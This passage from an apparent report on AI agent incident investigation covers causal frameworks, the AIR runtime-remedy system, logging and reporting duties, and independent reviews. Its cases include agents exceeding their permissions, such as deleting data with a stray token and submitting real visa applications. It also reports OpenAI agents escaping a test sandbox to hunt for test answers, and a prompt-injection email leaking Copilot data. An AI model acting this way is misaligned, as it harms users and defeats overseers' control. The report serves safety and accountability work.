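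In the worse case, the service reports only that all 12 deletions succeeded. The operator can still revoke the token, make a new backup and save its own records, but it can establish much less in the review.

| Question | With the provider's records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| When did the backups disappear? | 3 November, just after 14:02 | Between 1 and 8 November |
| Which call destroyed them? | The deletion of `vol-test-7` | One of the 12 deletions, or perhaps none of them |
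| Did the agent exceed its task? | No | No, according to the operator's log |
| Why did the deletion affect the backups? | The service had moved them onto that volume | Unknown |
| Does another copy survive at the service? | No | Unknown |
| Are other customers at risk? | Yes, if the service moved their backups too | Unknown |
| What would prevent a repeat? | A check in the deletion program | Unknown, though a second copy would limit the damage |

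Daily tests would have reduced the number of suspect deletions from 12 to about two, but the operator still couldn't have ruled out a disk failure unrelated to the agent.

Missing records can also lead the operator to fix the wrong thing. The operator has a detailed log of the agent's behaviour but none of the service's, and it can change only the agent. So it may well restrict the agent, which did nothing wrong, and leave the deletion program unchanged.

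### A framework for finding the factors

A reviewer also needs a list of possible causes to check. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt one from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

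- **System factors** come from how people built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation. They include an unclear task, tools with faults or excessive access, and missing, misleading or malicious information.
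- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

In this scheme, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. The groups can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever one points to a useful fix.

Applied to the two cases in this report's storage and PocketOS discussions, the framework gives quite different results:

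| Group | PocketOS | Storage example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor's guardrails did not stop the command | None is apparent |
| Contextual | A token with excessive permissions was within reach | The documentation was misleading, and the agent could not see where the backups were |
| Cognitive | The agent assumed the deletion affected only staging, and used a token meant for something else | The agent drew a conclusion from misleading information |

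The framework lists conclusions from misleading information as errors of understanding, so the last entry counts as one even though the agent's conclusion was reasonable. A reviewer who counted cognitive errors to decide whether to retrain a model would include it.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers (here, usually the operator) should keep for investigators, mainly because some of the data is sensitive.

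| Subject | Include in the report | Retain and provide on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs without sensitive details | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
| Agent | Exact versions, public documentation and settings such as the random seed | Training and design documents, change logs, and secure access to the model |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, services reached, instructions, access requirements and data collected about the user | Calls made or attempted, replies, errors, instructions given to the agent, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

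The entries on tools are the most useful for hidden side effects. One of them, "How it gained access", would have covered the stray token at PocketOS. The framework also suggests linking to archived copies of a tool's documentation from the time of the incident, which would preserve the misleading page in the storage example.

The recommendations address developers and deployers, who often can't supply the tool's state. An agent developer that runs its own browser can record what was in a shopping cart before and after a purchase, but the operator of the storage agent can't record which backups were on a volume, and the framework doesn't ask the storage service to retain anything. To work for remote tools, the framework would need a third column of duties for the tool provider.

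The paper's case study shows how little public information can establish. EchoLeak was a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public accounts show that the safeguards failed to block the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Determining which happened would require the logs, the model's written reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences, and even then the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

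Such logs may be deleted before the review. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreements with some approved customers to keep none. They recommend a standard retention period for complete logs, with longer periods when an investigation begins or when an agent does risky work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Deleting volumes seems risky enough to justify a longer period.

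### Responding while the agent is still running

A review takes days at least. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describe a system that performs a small version of the same work seconds after each tool call. A developer writes rules that name a tool, a condition to check after the tool runs, and a remedy. A rule for the storage example might look like this:

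```
rule @production_backup_lost
trigger delete_volume
check
the service lists fewer production backups
than it did before this call.
remediate
copy the production database to the second provider,
then notify the operator.
end
```

When the agent uses the named tool, AIR has it check the condition against the current state of its environment and the recent conversation. If the condition holds, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its task. It then writes a rule that blocks similar plans before they reach a tool.

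Xiao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on three kinds of simulated work: running code, handling household objects and using a web browser. These totals combine the published results for all the risk categories:

| Type of agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

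The paper reports success rates above 90% for detection, remedy and prevention. For code agents, the remedy rate excludes 445 of the 567 incidents because the researchers judged that no remedy applied to those types of incident, such as deleting or publishing sensitive files. For these, AIR could help only by preventing similar incidents later. It remedied all of the other 122.

The remedies work better when a person works them out in advance. When agents had to devise their own remedies instead of using the written ones, the success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for household tasks and from 97.7% to 76.6% for browser tasks. Rules that GPT-5 wrote detected 84.6% to 96.0% of incidents, but some of their remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

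The new blocking rules appeared to reduce incidents, which fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 over three rounds of 100 code tasks. The agents repeated the same tasks in each round, so the drop mostly shows that the rules prevent known incidents from recurring. The incident count also doesn't measure how many harmless plans the rules would have blocked.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. It increased the running time of safe tasks by about 40%. Detecting an incident took an average of 7 to 12 seconds, and the remedy took another 11 to 26 seconds. This is fast enough to copy a database before most disk failures but too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

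Using AIR on remote services presents two difficulties. The storage rule works only if the service lists its backups accurately and the agent looked at the list before the deletion. The researchers also wrote their rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, but nobody at the operator had thought of a volume deletion as a risk to backups.

An automatic remedy can also destroy evidence. One of the paper's sample rules deletes a phishing email from the inbox, but a later investigator would want that email. A better rule would first save a copy somewhere the agent can't reach.

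### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of duty, but only for particular AI systems and models. The logging duty in Article 12 covers only high-risk systems and starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Companies covered by the Act should check its current amended text for minimum retention periods and reporting deadlines before scheduling log deletion.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable models) to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, under which a report would include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. At that time the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

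These duties would probably not help in the storage example. An agent that tidies a storage account is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and neither the operator nor the storage service makes a general-purpose model. The operator would need a contract that gives it a right to the service's logs.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices covering the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before a system resumes work. They also ask for reports of both incidents and near misses.

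The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

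The deletion in the storage example would not meet this definition even if it happened during an evaluation, because the agent did what its operator asked and stayed within its permissions. Reporting rules that require misbehaviour by the agent will miss losses caused by a tool's hidden behaviour. It would be better to require a report for any serious, undeclared effect, whichever component caused it.

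### Who should investigate?

The companies that hold the evidence also have reasons to prefer certain conclusions. The argument over independent investigation intensified after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

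The best count of what the agents did also came from the target, Hugging Face, whose forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This is a reason to ask tool providers for records even when the model is the suspected cause.

METR proposed a procedure for such investigations on 28 July. As The Decoder describes it, the investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would work. For this they would need:

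- the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
- permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

In a more thorough investigation, investigators could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

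The investigation that followed was narrow. According to the investigators' statement, republished by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The limits on scope probably mattered more than any redactions, because METR's proposal treats tracing the behaviour's origin in training as half of the work.

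When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. That is good evidence about one review, but readers would never learn about a review that a company had vetoed unless somebody had announced it beforehand.

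GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident but that the EU does not require such an investigation, and that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. GovAI also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to identify which agent took an action. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. That proposal concerns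 testing, but evaluators who already knew the systems could presumably start an investigation much faster.

Companies have reasonable objections. Training data and scaffolding code are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a security failure can help the next attacker. Transcripts contain users' personal data, and a company may have promised customers not to keep or share them. Hoefer notes that a report of what failed and when engineers knew would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Ezell and colleagues add that secure systems for sharing such data do not exist yet, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it.

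Confidentiality and privacy are reasons to restrict who sees the evidence and what they publish, but they don't show that the company should investigate itself. A small outside team can read transcripts on the company's premises and publish findings without customers' data, much as the investigators did at OpenAI. The legal risk is harder to remove. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some protection when they report early and candidly. But if that protection also kept the facts from people who had suffered a loss, it would undermine the disclosure rules that help them prove a claim.

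For ordinary incidents, the strongest objection to an on-site investigation is the time it takes. Spending weeks at a storage company would be out of proportion to one customer's lost backups. A contract could instead let an engineer whom both companies trust read the relevant log entries under a confidentiality agreement. With a trace ID and a well-organized log, that might take an afternoon.

### The smallest useful audit trail

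An operator can't keep every record and a small provider won't share all of its own, but the records below should be enough to review most hidden side effects. Both companies need them only for calls that change data, and should keep them for longer than a loss could plausibly go unnoticed. Each company should also protect its entries with hashes and keep a copy of the latest hash outside the company.

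| Item | Question it answers | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and any limits on the task | What did the operator authorise? | Operator |
| The exact call, with its time and trace ID | What did the agent request? | Operator |
| The token's identifier and permissions, and any approval | Who or what allowed the call? | Operator |
| The tool's definition and documentation at the time | What could the agent have known beforehand? | Operator |
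| The reply | What could the agent have known afterwards? | Operator |
| The versions of the agent and model | Which software chose the call? | Operator |
| A log of changes to the model | Could an update explain the agent's behaviour? | Developer |
| Every change the call caused, including delayed ones | What did the call do? | Tool provider |
| The tool's version and where the affected data was stored | Why did the call have that effect? | Tool provider |
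| Requests passed on to suppliers, with the same trace ID | Did another company's system cause part of the harm? | Tool provider and each supplier |
| The date and result of each restore test | When was the data last known to be safe? | Operator |
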